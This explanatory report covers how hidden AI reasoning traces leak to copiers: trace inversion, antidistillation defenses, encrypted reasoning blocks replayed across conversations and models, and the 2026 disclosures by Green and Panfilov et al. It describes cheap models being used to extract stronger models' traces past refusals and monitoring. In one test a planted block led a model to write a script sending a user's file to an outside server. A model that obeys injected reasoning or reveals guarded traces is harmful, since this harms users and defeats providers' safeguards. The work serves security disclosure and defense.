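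The experiment on R1 separates the effect of the answers from that of the summaries. It also includes a student trained on R1's real traces, so we can use the formula from the previous section to calculate the share of the benefit given away. On JEEBench, R1's real traces raised the Qwen student's score from 28.3% to 43.7%. The weak inverter's substitutes raised it to 36.3%, providing 52% of the benefit (8.0 of 15.4 points). Without summaries, the substitutes raised it only to 29.7%, or 9% of the benefit. For the Llama student on MATH500, the shares were 46% with summaries and 15% without.

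So for a copier with only weak public models, most of what leaked came from the summaries. The strong inverter depended on them less. Its share on JEEBench fell from 57% to 32% without them, though it had the unrealistic advantage of having learned from the target's own traces. A company could make inversion harder by withholding summaries too, but then users couldn't read them.

In a few cases, students learned more from the substitute traces than from the real ones. The Qwen student scored 74.4% on MATH500 with the strong inverter's version of R1's traces and 72.2% with the real ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that R1's traces contain backtracking and dead ends, while an inverter that already has the answer writes a cleaner argument. If so, the wrong guess at 13 in the pencil trace might help a small student less than it seems. On JEEBench, however, the same student scored 43.7% with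 the real traces and 37.1% with the substitutes, so the detours may help more on harder questions.

Collecting 10,000 of GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries cost $173, excluding the training of the inverter and the student. The student scored 67.0% on MATH500 with 5,000 of them and 80.8% with 15,000. The researchers did not show how much it would have improved with an equal increase in R1's free traces.

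Lu and colleagues tested trace inversion independently, with less consistent results. They used two open Qwen3 models as targets and again used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the student. With the smaller target, inverted traces raised the student's score on the 2025 AIME from 2.2% to 20.0%, higher than the 13.3% it reached with real traces. But on the mathematics questions in JEEBench, inverted traces lowered its score from 32.2% to 23.9%, while real traces raised it to 48.5%. AIME is a short exam, so a few lucky answers could account for much of the AIME result. Lu and colleagues were also comparing inversion with their own method, so they had less reason to make inversion work as well as possible. They also found that some open models can be led to show reasoning similar to their hidden traces in their visible answers.

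Neither group tested a target far better than any public model, which is the case that matters most to a company. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be most useful there, because the target's outputs would contain more that the copier cannot get elsewhere. But inversion could also work less well there, because the inverter has to fill in the steps between the points a summary mentions, and a weaker model is more likely to get those steps wrong on harder problems.

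### Reinforcement learning makes rough substitutes good enough

Zhang and colleagues tested their students right after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious copier would go on to reinforcement learning, so a substitute would only need to produce occasional successes for that training to build on.

They tested this with the Llama-3.2-3B student and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher described in the previous section. Instead of a specially trained inverter, they had a small ordinary model expand each summary into a full solution. One test, GSM8K, contains grade-school word problems, while the other two contain competition mathematics. The scores after reinforcement learning were:

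| What the student trained on first | GSM8K | Competition mathematics, average of two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7% | 16.1% |
| Expanded summaries | 36.7% | 21.8% |
| Full traces | 48.7% | 21.5% |

On competition mathematics, after reinforcement learning, the student model trained on expanded summaries gained as much as the one trained on full traces. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces scored 13.1% and the other scored 10.4%, so an evaluation at that point would have overstated how effective concealment was.

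On the grade-school problems, however, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse than one that had learned nothing from the teacher. Averaged over all three tests, the expanded summaries gave away only 39% of the benefit. Javaheri and colleagues put more weight on the harder tests because a copier would mostly want help with problems its own model cannot solve. That is reasonable, but expanded summaries worked as well as full traces only on those harder tests.

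A second round of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, on harder questions, reversed the pattern. The student with expanded summaries caught up on GSM8K (49.0% to 48.4%) but fell behind on competition mathematics (22.1% to 24.3%). One of the two competition tests has only 500 questions, and a score near 20% on it has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so neither the tie in the first round nor the small gap in the second is very reliable. The first-round gain of nearly 6 points over reinforcement learning alone is much harder to attribute to chance.

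To check where the benefit came from, the researchers also had the expanding model write solutions without seeing the teacher's summaries. Training on these solutions gave the student no lasting advantage, so the information must have come from the summaries. This is better evidence of a leak from the target than Zhang and colleagues' results with the strong inverter, where R1's public traces could explain most of the gain.

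Javaheri and colleagues then used the summaries and answers that GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3.6 return to ordinary customers. After reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded versions of this output did about as well as students trained on the real traces of GPT-5 mini and Claude, though the GPT-5 mini students again had some losses on GSM8K. The researchers had no real Gemini traces for comparison.

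The summaries gave away so much partly because the questions needed little reasoning. One was to count the orders in which someone can eat 3 apples, 2 oranges and 2 bananas. GPT-5 mini's summary gave the formula, the arithmetic, the result of 210 and a second way to derive it, which left out hardly any of the reasoning. Summaries of much longer work have to leave out more, so a model expanding them into full traces would have to invent more.

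### Defenses that alter the text

A company could also let customers see the reasoning but alter it to make it less useful for training other models. Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, does this while the teacher model is generating text. At each step, it uses a stand-in student model to estimate which tokens should harm a student trained on them, and favors those tokens. Stronger alterations also cause the teacher to make more mistakes.

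Javaheri and colleagues tested two levels that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10% and 30% relative to normal. The figures are averages over the three mathematics tests:

| Student | Stage | Unaltered traces | 10% loss | 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | before reinforcement learning | 38.0% | 34.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | after | 40.6% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before reinforcement learning | 18.5% | 17.1% | 14.0% |
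| Llama-3.2-3B | after | 27.9% | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The damage to the Qwen student disappeared after reinforcement learning, and the researchers present this as an example of a defense that seems to work and then fails. It is a weak example, because the same student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning and no traces. After reinforcement learning, even unaltered traces added almost nothing, so the defense had little benefit to remove. Only an extreme alteration, which destroyed 86% of the teacher's accuracy, did lasting damage.

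The defense worked for the Llama student, which did benefit from traces. Students trained on altered traces ended up below the 24.3% that reinforcement learning achieved alone. The paper's title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is too strong for this result, and the researchers concede that the method can sometimes work. They suspect that the students did worse simply because their teacher was worse. They also object on practical grounds that weaker alterations did not harm the student, while a model that loses a tenth of its accuracy would be hard to sell.

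They think any defense that works on single responses will face the same difficulty. A mathematician and someone copying the model may ask for the same proof, and both need all the steps, so the company cannot remove steps for one without removing them for the other. It can refuse whole subjects, such as dangerous cybersecurity questions, where fewer honest customers lose out. But inversion works from correct answers and readable summaries, so altering the hidden trace does not prevent it.

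### Why OpenAI found a lasting advantage for full traces

In OpenAI's experiment, the student trained on full traces was still 8 to 10 points ahead of the one trained on summaries after reinforcement learning, at the largest reasoning budget. Javaheri and colleagues found no such lead on competition mathematics after one round of training. Much of this conflict comes from a difference in the summaries. OpenAI's student learned from summaries that O'Shei describes as "high-level", while Javaheri and colleagues' Llama student learned from summaries that another model had first expanded. Unexpanded summaries gave the Llama student no lasting benefit, which agrees with OpenAI's result. OpenAI's result therefore does not rule out that a copier could make up the difference by expanding the summaries.

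Expanded summaries might still have failed in OpenAI's setting, mainly because the work there could run much longer. Javaheri and colleagues limited their students' answers to 2,048 tokens, while OpenAI allowed up to about 520,000 by its weighted count. OpenAI's summary-trained student was still ahead on ExploitBench at about 16,000 tokens, so the mathematics experiment was well below the length at which full traces became more useful than summaries. Javaheri and colleagues also tried a longer limit during reinforcement learning, but it made no difference, so their students had little use for more tokens on these questions.

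How much a copier can reconstruct from a summary also depends on the task. A competition problem has one short answer and often a solution that fits on a page, and even a small model can fill in the algebra between the summarized steps. Exploiting a weakness in a browser may take hundreds of attempts, each depending on how the software responded to the last, and a model expanding a summary of that work would have to guess at responses it never saw. But an agent's visible commands give a copier more to work from, as in *CoT-Proxy*. Javaheri and colleagues expect their result to carry over to agents for this reason, but they tested only mathematics.

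The students also differed in ability. Javaheri and colleagues had limited computing power, so they used students of at most 3 billion parameters for reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's student was capable enough to attempt browser exploits. Stronger students may benefit more from fine detail, which summaries are likely to omit. The small student in the mathematics experiment learned no more from Claude's real traces than from a free model's. Because that experiment could not detect what is special about Claude's traces, it could not measure how much of it a summary loses.

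The amount of reinforcement learning is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI used only a light version, and its student trained on summaries might have caught up if the run had been longer. But the light version narrowed the gap on only one of OpenAI's two tests, and in the mathematics experiment a small gap appeared on the harder questions only after a second round of training.

OpenAI could test the second premise directly by adding a third student model to its experiment, trained on expanded summaries of the same cybersecurity work. It is best placed to do this because it has both the summaries and the full traces of its strongest models. So far, the evidence against the premise comes from small student models and problems with short solutions.

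## How hidden reasoning travels through an API, and the first warning

The third premise is that the hidden trace stays hidden. This depends partly on how companies handle encrypted reasoning blocks, which carry traces to API customers and back in unreadable form. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green reported that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted blocks taken from other conversations and accounts. He could do little with this, and neither company accepted that it was a security flaw.

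### Why a model needs its earlier reasoning

A language model has no memory between requests, so when a user sends another message, the model has to read the whole conversation again from the beginning. The customer's software can resend the earlier questions and answers, but not a reasoning trace it never received.

Losing the trace does the most harm when a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that opens files. Suppose a coding agent is finding out why a website logs people out after an hour. The model considers three explanations, rules out one, and calls a tool to open a file that should show which of the other two is right. It then has to stop, because the customer's software opens the file and sends the contents in a new request. Without the trace, the model has a record of the tool call but not the reason for it. It has to repeat the reasoning, and the customer pays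 for the extra tokens.

Anthropic therefore requires developers to return the trace during a tool task and recommends returning it at other times. In June 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* strongly recommended returning the trace during tool use because this gives better results with fewer tokens.

Newer models also use old reasoning for longer, so a trace may now be useful for as long as the conversation lasts. Earlier Claude models dropped a trace once the user sent a new message, but most models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* and later documentation. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6.

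### Why the customer carries the trace

A company that hides traces can give a model its earlier reasoning in two ways. It can store the trace on its own servers, or it can give the customer a copy that the customer cannot read. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that the real purpose of OpenAI's newer API is to make this possible, because the older API had no way to preserve reasoning that OpenAI wanted to keep secret. In his view, customers could do everything else the newer API offers just as well by resending the conversation themselves.

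OpenAI uses both methods. Its newer API stores conversations by default, so a customer's next request can refer to the previous response. If the customer turns storage off, the API returns the trace in an encrypted block instead. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each trace, whether or not the customer asks for a summary. Google calls its version a thought signature, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says developers must return it in later requests for the model to keep the full context.

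With this design, the company does not have to store the traces, as Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Disk space is probably a small part of the benefit, since a trace of 6,000 tokens takes up only about 25 kilobytes as plain text. It is harder to have the right trace ready on whichever server handles the next request, and to decide how long to keep it for a customer who may come back in a minute or a year. Google Cloud avoids that decision because its signatures don't expire, so a customer can resume a saved conversation at any time. Still, storage can't be prohibitively expensive, because OpenAI provides it by default.

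Privacy is a stronger reason. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which OpenAI promises not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) restates this promise. Storing traces would undermine the promise, because traces often repeat and discuss the prompt. For these customers, OpenAI treats storage as switched off even if a request turns it on. It can discard the trace and still let the model continue from it by decrypting the customer's copy, stored in encrypted blocks, when the next request arrives.

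Privacy explains the design less well in some cases. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who wanted to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those customers still carried their traces in encrypted form, even though Anthropic was keeping data about their use.

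### Confidentiality, integrity and binding

A block needs three separate protections, so encrypting it is not enough to make it safe. An encrypted block is like a doctor's notes at a clinic that keeps no files. After each visit, the doctor locks the notes in a steel box and gives the box to the patient, who brings it back next time.

- **Confidentiality** means that the patient cannot read the notes. The clinic has the only key.
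- **Integrity** means that the patient cannot change the notes without the clinic noticing. A seal on the lid breaks if anyone tampers with the box, and the clinic refuses a box with a broken seal.
- **Binding** means that the clinic accepts the box only from the patient it belongs to. The clinic writes the patient's name under the seal and checks it at the door.

If the clinic forgets the names, the locks and seals still work, but the receptionist will accept Ben's box from Anna because its seal is intact. The doctor will then open the box, treat Anna according to Ben's notes, and perhaps mention something from them. Security researchers call this a replay, because Anna has presented something genuine in the wrong setting without picking the lock or breaking the seal.

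Confidentiality keeps a copier from directly reading the trace in a reasoning block. Integrity keeps a customer from rewriting the trace, which could otherwise be a way to steer the model, as Panfilov and colleagues note. For instance, a customer might insert a thought that a dangerous request had already passed a safety check. Binding ties the block to the conversation, account or model it came from.

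A common kind of encryption, called authenticated encryption, provides confidentiality and integrity together. In outline, the company computes

block = Encrypt(key, trace, context)

The key is a secret number that only the company has. The context is information that the company does not need to hide but must supply again to decrypt the block. Decryption fails if anyone has changed the block or if the context is different from the original.

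The company decides what to include in the context. If it includes the account and the conversation, the block opens only in that account and conversation. If it leaves them out, the encryption still works, but any unaltered block opens wherever the company uses the same key. Panfilov and colleagues found that a block's unencrypted header may specify the model, the type of block, the version and which key to use. None of these identifies an account or a conversation. As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme, so outsiders had to infer the rules from what the APIs accepted.

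Anthropic's blocks needed integrity before they needed confidentiality. Anthropic calls the encrypted field a "signature", which normally means a mark that proves where a text came from. The name made sense for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed customers most of its trace, so the field mainly had to prove that a returned trace was genuine. Claude 4 showed summaries, so the field also had to carry the hidden text. This would explain why Anthropic's documentation describes Claude 4 signatures as significantly longer than earlier ones.

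Leaving blocks unbound also had practical advantages. Panfilov and colleagues explain that when a block works with several models, a customer can switch models, or the provider can reroute a request, without losing the reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic's documentation presented similar portability as a feature. Blocks made through Anthropic's own API would also work through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and vice versa.

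Unbound blocks are riskier here than in most software. Websites routinely store encrypted data in a visitor's browser and retrieve it later, but usually an ordinary program reads it and follows fixed rules for using it. A reasoning block is read by a language model, which is built to answer whatever the customer asks. Once the server has decrypted the block, the encryption can't stop the model from repeating the contents in its answer. The company then has to rely on the model refusing to repeat them, or on a filter that catches them in the answer.

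### What Green found

Green came across the encrypted blocks by accident when he was connecting a software agent to Claude and got an error message about a signature in a "thinking" block. He wondered why anyone would sign a model's thoughts, and spent a weekend testing the blocks with the help of OpenAI's coding agent. He described the results on May 29, 2026 in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*.

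Confidentiality and integrity held up in his tests. The blocks looked like random characters and were longer when a model had reasoned more. If he changed any part of the encrypted data, the API returned an error. Anthropic's blocks had several unreadable fields, and he could not swap a field in one block for the same field from another.

Neither company's API bound a block to its original context. Both accepted an old block, as long as he had not altered it, later in the same conversation, in a different conversation, and in a different customer's account. OpenAI's API also accepted blocks from one model in a request to another, while Claude models were stricter about this.

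Green concluded that each company was probably using one key to protect all its customers' reasoning. This is the simplest explanation, but a company could also use many keys, with each block's header identifying the key that opens it, and still fail to check who was sending the block. A replayed block would be accepted either way. The difference matters more to customers with zero data retention, because a single key that rarely changes could open the reasoning of every one of them if it leaked.

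The lack of an error message proved only that a replayed block was genuine, because an API might accept the block and then ignore it. OpenAI's guide told developers that its systems would ignore reasoning that was not relevant to the current task, and Anthropic's API automatically removed old reasoning for some models. Green therefore also had to find out whether the model was reading what he replayed. Usually he could not tell, because the model answered as if nothing had happened.

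Some replays did have a visible effect. In the clearest case, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a Social Security number in one conversation. Green replayed the block in a new conversation under another account, and the model produced the same number, although it appeared nowhere else in the new conversation. A model is extremely unlikely to guess a nine-digit number, so the number must have come from the replayed reasoning. This case shows that replay could carry information between accounts, but not how often it would work.

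Green then tried to extract something more valuable, a secret that he had told a model to think about but not reveal to the user. He replayed the resulting reasoning block in a conversation where he encouraged the model to disclose everything. The model mostly followed the original instruction. Green suspected that some wording would get around this, but he didn't find it. He also showed that the length of a model's reasoning and the time it takes can reveal facts that the model withholds from its answer, even when the reasoning text is encrypted.

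### How the companies replied

Green reported the replays and the leaks through length and timing to both companies' bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. Only his account of the replies is public. He writes that OpenAI called his report unreproducible and that he sent his test scripts too late to change the outcome. OpenAI's reviewers may have seen nothing unusual, since most replays in Green's tests had no visible effect.

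Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in either finding, but that it might change its documentation to warn developers to be more careful. He thought this was reasonable, except that it relied on developers to follow the warning. Many businesses build chat services on these APIs, and he worried that a badly written service might let a malicious user insert an encrypted block into the conversation. The model could then treat the block as its own earlier reasoning and behave unpredictably, and the business would be unable to read it.

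He still advised both companies to manage their keys better and to stop accepting blocks from other conversations or accounts. He could not name a serious attack that this would prevent, but he argued that it is better to be "patching holes before you see the water coming through them". He also thought that a company that considers reasoning worth encrypting should encrypt it properly. Both companies later added forms of binding.

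### Why the finding could seem minor

In May 2026, a reader could reasonably think that little was at stake. Green had not broken the encryption or recovered a full trace, and he asked readers to keep their expectations low. The Social Security number came from a test he had set up himself, and replaying one of his own blocks had told him nothing he didn't already know. He acknowledged that his replays showed only that an encrypted block might contain things he could already make a model write openly.

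Learning someone else's secrets seemed to require a copy of that person's blocks, which the customer's software would normally hold. Even with the blocks, the models had mostly refused to disclose what Green had told them to withhold. Some of the portability was deliberate, so a company could see the replays as a useful feature that worked slightly more broadly than intended.

This view gave too much weight to the models' refusals. Green had tried for only one weekend, so the fact that he found no way around them was weak evidence that none existed. He had also been looking mainly for secrets, such as passwords or confidential instructions. A copier wants the ordinary reasoning in the trace, including the wrong guesses and the checks, and does not need another customer's blocks to get it. The copier can pay for as many blocks as it likes and already knows the questions and answers that go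 with them. Green's tests did not settle whether a model would protect ordinary reasoning as firmly as a secret it had been explicitly told to keep.

A copier also didn't have to persuade the model that had written the trace to reveal it, because OpenAI's API had accepted blocks from one model in requests to another. Even a well-guarded model's trace was therefore only as safe as the least guarded model that could read it. Green published partly in the hope that someone else would take the work further. On August 11 he added to his post that a group of European researchers had turned his idea into a working attack and used it to recover whole traces.

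## The August 2026 disclosure at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Panfilov and colleagues, the European group that took up Green's idea, worked on a project led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute in Germany. In early July 2026 they found that all three companies let cheap, lightly guarded models read encrypted reasoning blocks from more capable, better guarded ones. The researchers could then get the cheap models to write out the contents. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the companies' servers decrypted the blocks by design and passed the text to the cheap models.

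### How a cheap model exposed an expensive one's reasoning

Companies train their strongest models to refuse to disclose their reasoning. They may also filter suspicious requests and block answers that match the hidden text. Panfilov and colleagues consider it possible but difficult to get past all of these defenses and extract a trace directly from such a model. Models built mainly for speed and low cost often have weaker defenses. If one of them can read the strong model's blocks, someone can ask it for the reasoning instead, and the strong model's refusals no longer protect that reasoning.

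The arrangement also weakens monitoring. A company looking for copiers would naturally watch the requests to its best models, where the copier appears to be asking ordinary questions and getting ordinary answers, but the requests that would reveal the copying go to the cheap model.

Panfilov and colleagues distinguish whether a block can be moved between conversations, between accounts and between models. A copier working from one account only needs to move blocks between conversations and between models. Tying blocks to accounts, one of the measures Green had recommended, would therefore not have stopped this copier, but tying them to conversations would have.

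Portability between accounts mainly endangers other customers. It allowed outsiders to read private data in blocks that people had published with their session logs, and it allowed an attacker to plant a block containing a hidden instruction in someone else's session. When the researchers planted such a block in a session with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model treated the planted reasoning as its own and wrote a script that would have sent the user's file to an outside server. Green had raised a similar concern in May. Portability between accounts also helps anyone trying to copy a model's capabilities, because published blocks contain reasoning that somebody else has already paid for.

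Customers can have a legitimate reason to move reasoning from one model to another, such as switching to a cheaper model in the middle of a task. But this is also the riskiest kind of switch, because it gives a strong model's reasoning to a weaker one. A company could let customers switch to a stronger model without taking the same risk.

### Which models could read which blocks

The researchers took six models from each company and tested whether each could read the others' blocks. They counted a pairing as compatible only if the receiving model made use of the reasoning. This avoids a problem in Green's tests, where an API might accept a block and the model might then ignore it. With six models there are 30 pairings of one model's block with a different model. In July 2026, the results were:

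| Company | Compatible pairings, out of 30 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 | No other model could read Claude Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | 15 | The three older models could read only their own blocks |
| Google | 30 | None among these six models |

The blocks are fully interchangeable across the Google models in the table, but less so across Anthropic's models and even less across OpenAI's. The paper's abstract overstates this by describing them as fully interchangeable across a provider's models.

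At Anthropic, the exception was Fable 5, the most capable of the six models. It could read the other models' blocks, but none of them could read its blocks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the six, could read the blocks of every other model except Fable 5, including those of Opus 4.8, which the researchers describe as heavily safeguarded. Extraction was also easy to repeat, because the same approach worked without changes throughout the researchers' main test. That test covered Opus 4.8 and five other Claude models but not Fable 5, so it does not show that anyone could get Fable 5's traces this way. Anthropic evidently had a way to limit which models could read a block, but in July it was using it for only one of these six models.

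This account of Anthropic differs from *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, where Green reported that Claude models were stricter than OpenAI's about accepting each other's blocks. He may have tested different models, or Anthropic may have changed its rules between May and July.

Whether one OpenAI model could read another's reasoning blocks depended on their generation. The three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, could read one another's blocks and those of the older models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini. The older models could not read blocks from GPT-5.6 or from each other. This kept new reasoning away from old models with possibly outdated defenses, but Luna, the least capable of the three new models, could still read the reasoning of Sol, a frontier model with much stronger safeguards.

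The rule still made extraction harder, because it left the researchers with Luna, which is more capable than Haiku 4.5 and had some protection of its own. They had to get around OpenAI's safeguards against distillation, and no single approach worked for every block, but the restrictions did not keep the traces hidden.

The rule could also make older models' traces less secure. GPT-5 mini could not read GPT-5's blocks, but Luna could. When a company releases a cheap model that reads blocks from earlier generations, the older traces become only as secure as the new model makes them, because anyone who kept old blocks can try them on it.

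Google had no such barrier between the models in the table. Even Gemini Robotics 1.6, a model for robots, could read blocks from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found one limit outside the table. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made no use of reasoning from the older 2.5 series, although the robotics model could read it. A company could plausibly overlook a specialized product when deciding which models need training to protect the reasoning of its general-purpose ones.

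Of the 18 models in the three companies' tables, Fable 5 was the only one whose blocks no other model could read.

### Was the recovered text genuine?

A language model asked for a hidden trace may make one up. The researchers couldn't check for this by comparing the recovered text with the original, because only the companies had the original. But they did have a reliable figure for each original's length. Customers pay for hidden reasoning by the token, so the APIs report how many tokens of it a model produced.

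For each model in this test, the researchers used 120 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. They recovered a trace for each problem and had the model that wrote the original count the tokens in the recovered text. Using the same model matters because different models divide text into tokens differently. The comparison was

length ratio = tokens in the recovered text ÷ reasoning tokens the API reported

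A ratio of 1 means that the two texts are equally long. Panfilov and colleagues report a median of 1.00 for all three companies in a blog post about the work, written by Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk. Between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length. The recovered traces contained about five times as much text as the summaries, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues had estimated for GPT-5 mini from token counts alone.

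A model making up a trace might produce a plausible one, but it would have no good way to determine whether the original ran to 2,000 tokens or 9,000. Even Zhang and colleagues' weaker inverter, which they had trained to write realistic traces, produced texts 19% too short on average. Matching the length to within 5% on problem after problem therefore suggests that the cheap models were working through the actual text.

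The content of the recovered text also suggests that it is genuine. In the paper's example from Anthropic, Haiku received Opus's encrypted block without the original question, so it could only have learned the problem from the block. The researchers also recovered 704 private items, such as names, passwords and access keys, from real users' published sessions, and 640 of them also appeared in the visible part of the logs. Although a model might guess a common name, it could hardly guess a long random key.

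None of this establishes that the wording is exact. If someone copied the pencil trace from the first section and changed every 13 to 15, the length would stay the same but the reasoning would be wrong. A close paraphrase, or a copy that left out one passage and repeated another, could also have about the right length. For a 6,000-token trace, 5% is 300 tokens, so a recovered text could lack a passage longer than the whole pencil trace and still fall within the margin. The remaining 11% to 18% of the recovered texts fell outside it.

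Panfilov and colleagues are inconsistent about how accurate the recovered traces are. They write in the abstract that the cheap model outputs the trace "verbatim", but in the body of the paper they call the models "fuzzy" decoders and acknowledge that exact agreement cannot be guaranteed. The blog post claims that the recovered text is accurate enough to treat as the original. That is probably true for training a student model, which can learn from a trace with a few altered words. Even traces that another model had invented from summaries were useful in some of the experiments described earlier. The recovered text is less reliable for establishing exactly what a model wrote at one point in its reasoning, because a single changed word could reverse the meaning.

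The test also covered only fairly short reasoning, because the researchers set a limit of 12,000 tokens, and the longest traces clustered at that limit. In OpenAI's experiment, full traces had their clearest advantage over summaries at a far larger budget. A cheap model might make more mistakes when repeating a very long text, or lose its place. The length test therefore doesn't show how well the method would have worked on the long traces that a serious rival would probably want most.

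### What a recovered trace cost

Panfilov and colleagues estimated that recovering 10,000 traces through Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, or about 7 cents a trace. They used Anthropic's normal prices, which total $6 for a million tokens read and a million written, and assumed that the model would read 12,000 tokens and write 12,000 for each trace. A typical trace could well cost less, since the DeepSeek-R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues measured averaged about half that length.

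The $720 covers only the recovery. A copier would first have to pay for the stronger model's answers to 10,000 questions, which would usually cost more. But anyone training on the answers would have to pay for them anyway, and that bill already includes the hidden reasoning. The relevant figure for the third premise is the extra cost of recovering each trace, about 7 cents. At that rate, recovering 280,000 traces, about as many as Griot and colleagues collected from each of their open teachers, would have cost roughly $20,000.

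These sums are small for a company that wants to build a competing model, and even a university group could afford to work on a large scale. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $30,000 on API use for their whole study, which included controlled tests and the decoding of 315,320 blocks from published sessions. Other people had already paid for the original reasoning in those blocks.

The estimate is less informative about the other two companies because it uses the price of an Anthropic model and a method that worked at Anthropic without adjustment. At OpenAI, the researchers had to make repeated attempts, which would raise the cost, and they give no comparable figure. The estimate also leaves out the work of finding the flaw and the risk that a company might notice and close the copier's accounts. The true cost was therefore more than 7 cents, though a determined rival could probably have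 borne it.

Even so, the third premise did not hold at any of the three companies in July 2026, except for Fable 5 and perhaps other models the researchers did not test. The secrecy of most traces depended on customers not knowing what a cheap model could do with them. How much a copier would have gained depends on the student model and the problems.

The leak also made hiding traces less effective at keeping harmful content from users. The researchers adapted a question about stealing cars from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models. They asked Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with ways manufacturers could improve security. The answer was harmless, but the recovered reasoning discussed particular makes and their weaknesses.

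This was a single demonstration, and much of the information was already public. But it exposes a problem for companies that deliberately exempt the trace from some safety training so that they can monitor it. Checking a model's visible answer for dangerous details doesn't help if a customer can get those details from the trace.

### The disclosure and the repair

Before publishing, the researchers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the full technical details, along with early results from their search of published logs. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. Much of the published material came from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site.

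Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all acknowledged receiving the report, according to the paper. The researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks afterwards, and they state that their main results were not reproducible as of August 2026. They attribute this to measures the companies took in response. The researchers had done their testing in early July, so the repair was done within weeks.

In May, Anthropic and OpenAI had not accepted that Green's similar report described a security flaw, but the second report came with thousands of recovered traces and a way to check them. In their blog post, Panfilov and colleagues treat the quick repairs as proof that the problem was serious. The repairs suggest at least that the companies no longer considered portable blocks harmless. But acknowledging the report doesn't mean the companies agreed with all of it, and neither the paper nor the blog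 post quotes their replies.

Anthropic later acknowledged that encryption alone had not kept its reasoning traces hidden. *Preserved thinking*, a help article about changes to the company's API, says that a user could get Claude to "decrypt and print its reasoning" by altering the conversation before a block of encrypted reasoning. The article calls such alterations a common and publicly documented technique for industrial-scale distillation. It doesn't mention Panfilov and colleagues or say how accurate the printed reasoning was.

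The same article mentions existing restrictions on the method the researchers had exploited, which was to pass reasoning from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's release notes state that, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, only the model that produced a reasoning block or a newer model can read it, and the API discards the block if a customer sends it to an earlier model. In the July test, the other five Claude models already could not read Fable 5's blocks, so the rule continued a protection that Anthropic had begun before the paper came out.

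It is less clear which change stopped the attacks in August. According to the blog post, providers tightened their checks on returned blocks, for instance by including information about the session, so that a block works only in its original conversation and with its original model. Anthropic did begin checking the surrounding conversation, but at first only for accounts created on or after August 31, and Green had already reported the researchers' success on August 11. The restrictions on less capable models therefore more likely explain the early repair at Anthropic. The blog post also overstates the restriction for Anthropic's later models, since Fable 5.1 still accepts blocks from several earlier ones.

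Other researchers had probably also found ways to read hidden traces. According to the blog post, many reported similar techniques after Panfilov and colleagues published.

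## Extraction campaigns and the second leak at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that outsiders had replayed encrypted reasoning blocks on a large scale to recover the text inside. Both blamed Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, and Anthropic also blamed DeepSeek. American companies had by then been complaining about distillation for months, but mostly about copying of ordinary answers.

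### The accusations of February 2026

In a memo to the US House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using distillation to free-ride on American models and reported new methods for getting around its own safeguards, according to Asia Times. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access the models, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

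Google's accusation that month was more directly about reasoning. Its Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that aimed more than 100,000 prompts at Gemini's reasoning. That figure is the number of prompts, not the number of traces obtained.

Anthropic reported the largest figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

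Most of this traffic seems to have been ordinary harvesting of answers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic says it targeted programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of this requires hidden traces, and the *CoT-Proxy* experiments suggest that a student model can learn a good deal from an agent's visible actions. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which works even if the copier can't see the reasoning behind them.

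DeepSeek and Moonshot did target reasoning as well. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at over 150,000 exchanges, and some of its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Like trace inversion, this produces a substitute trace, but the target model writes it. This method requires no flaw in the API, and hiding the real trace doesn't prevent it. Moonshot's campaign involved over 3.4 million exchanges, and in a later phase it tried to "extract and reconstruct" Claude's traces. Anthropic did not report whether Moonshot succeeded.

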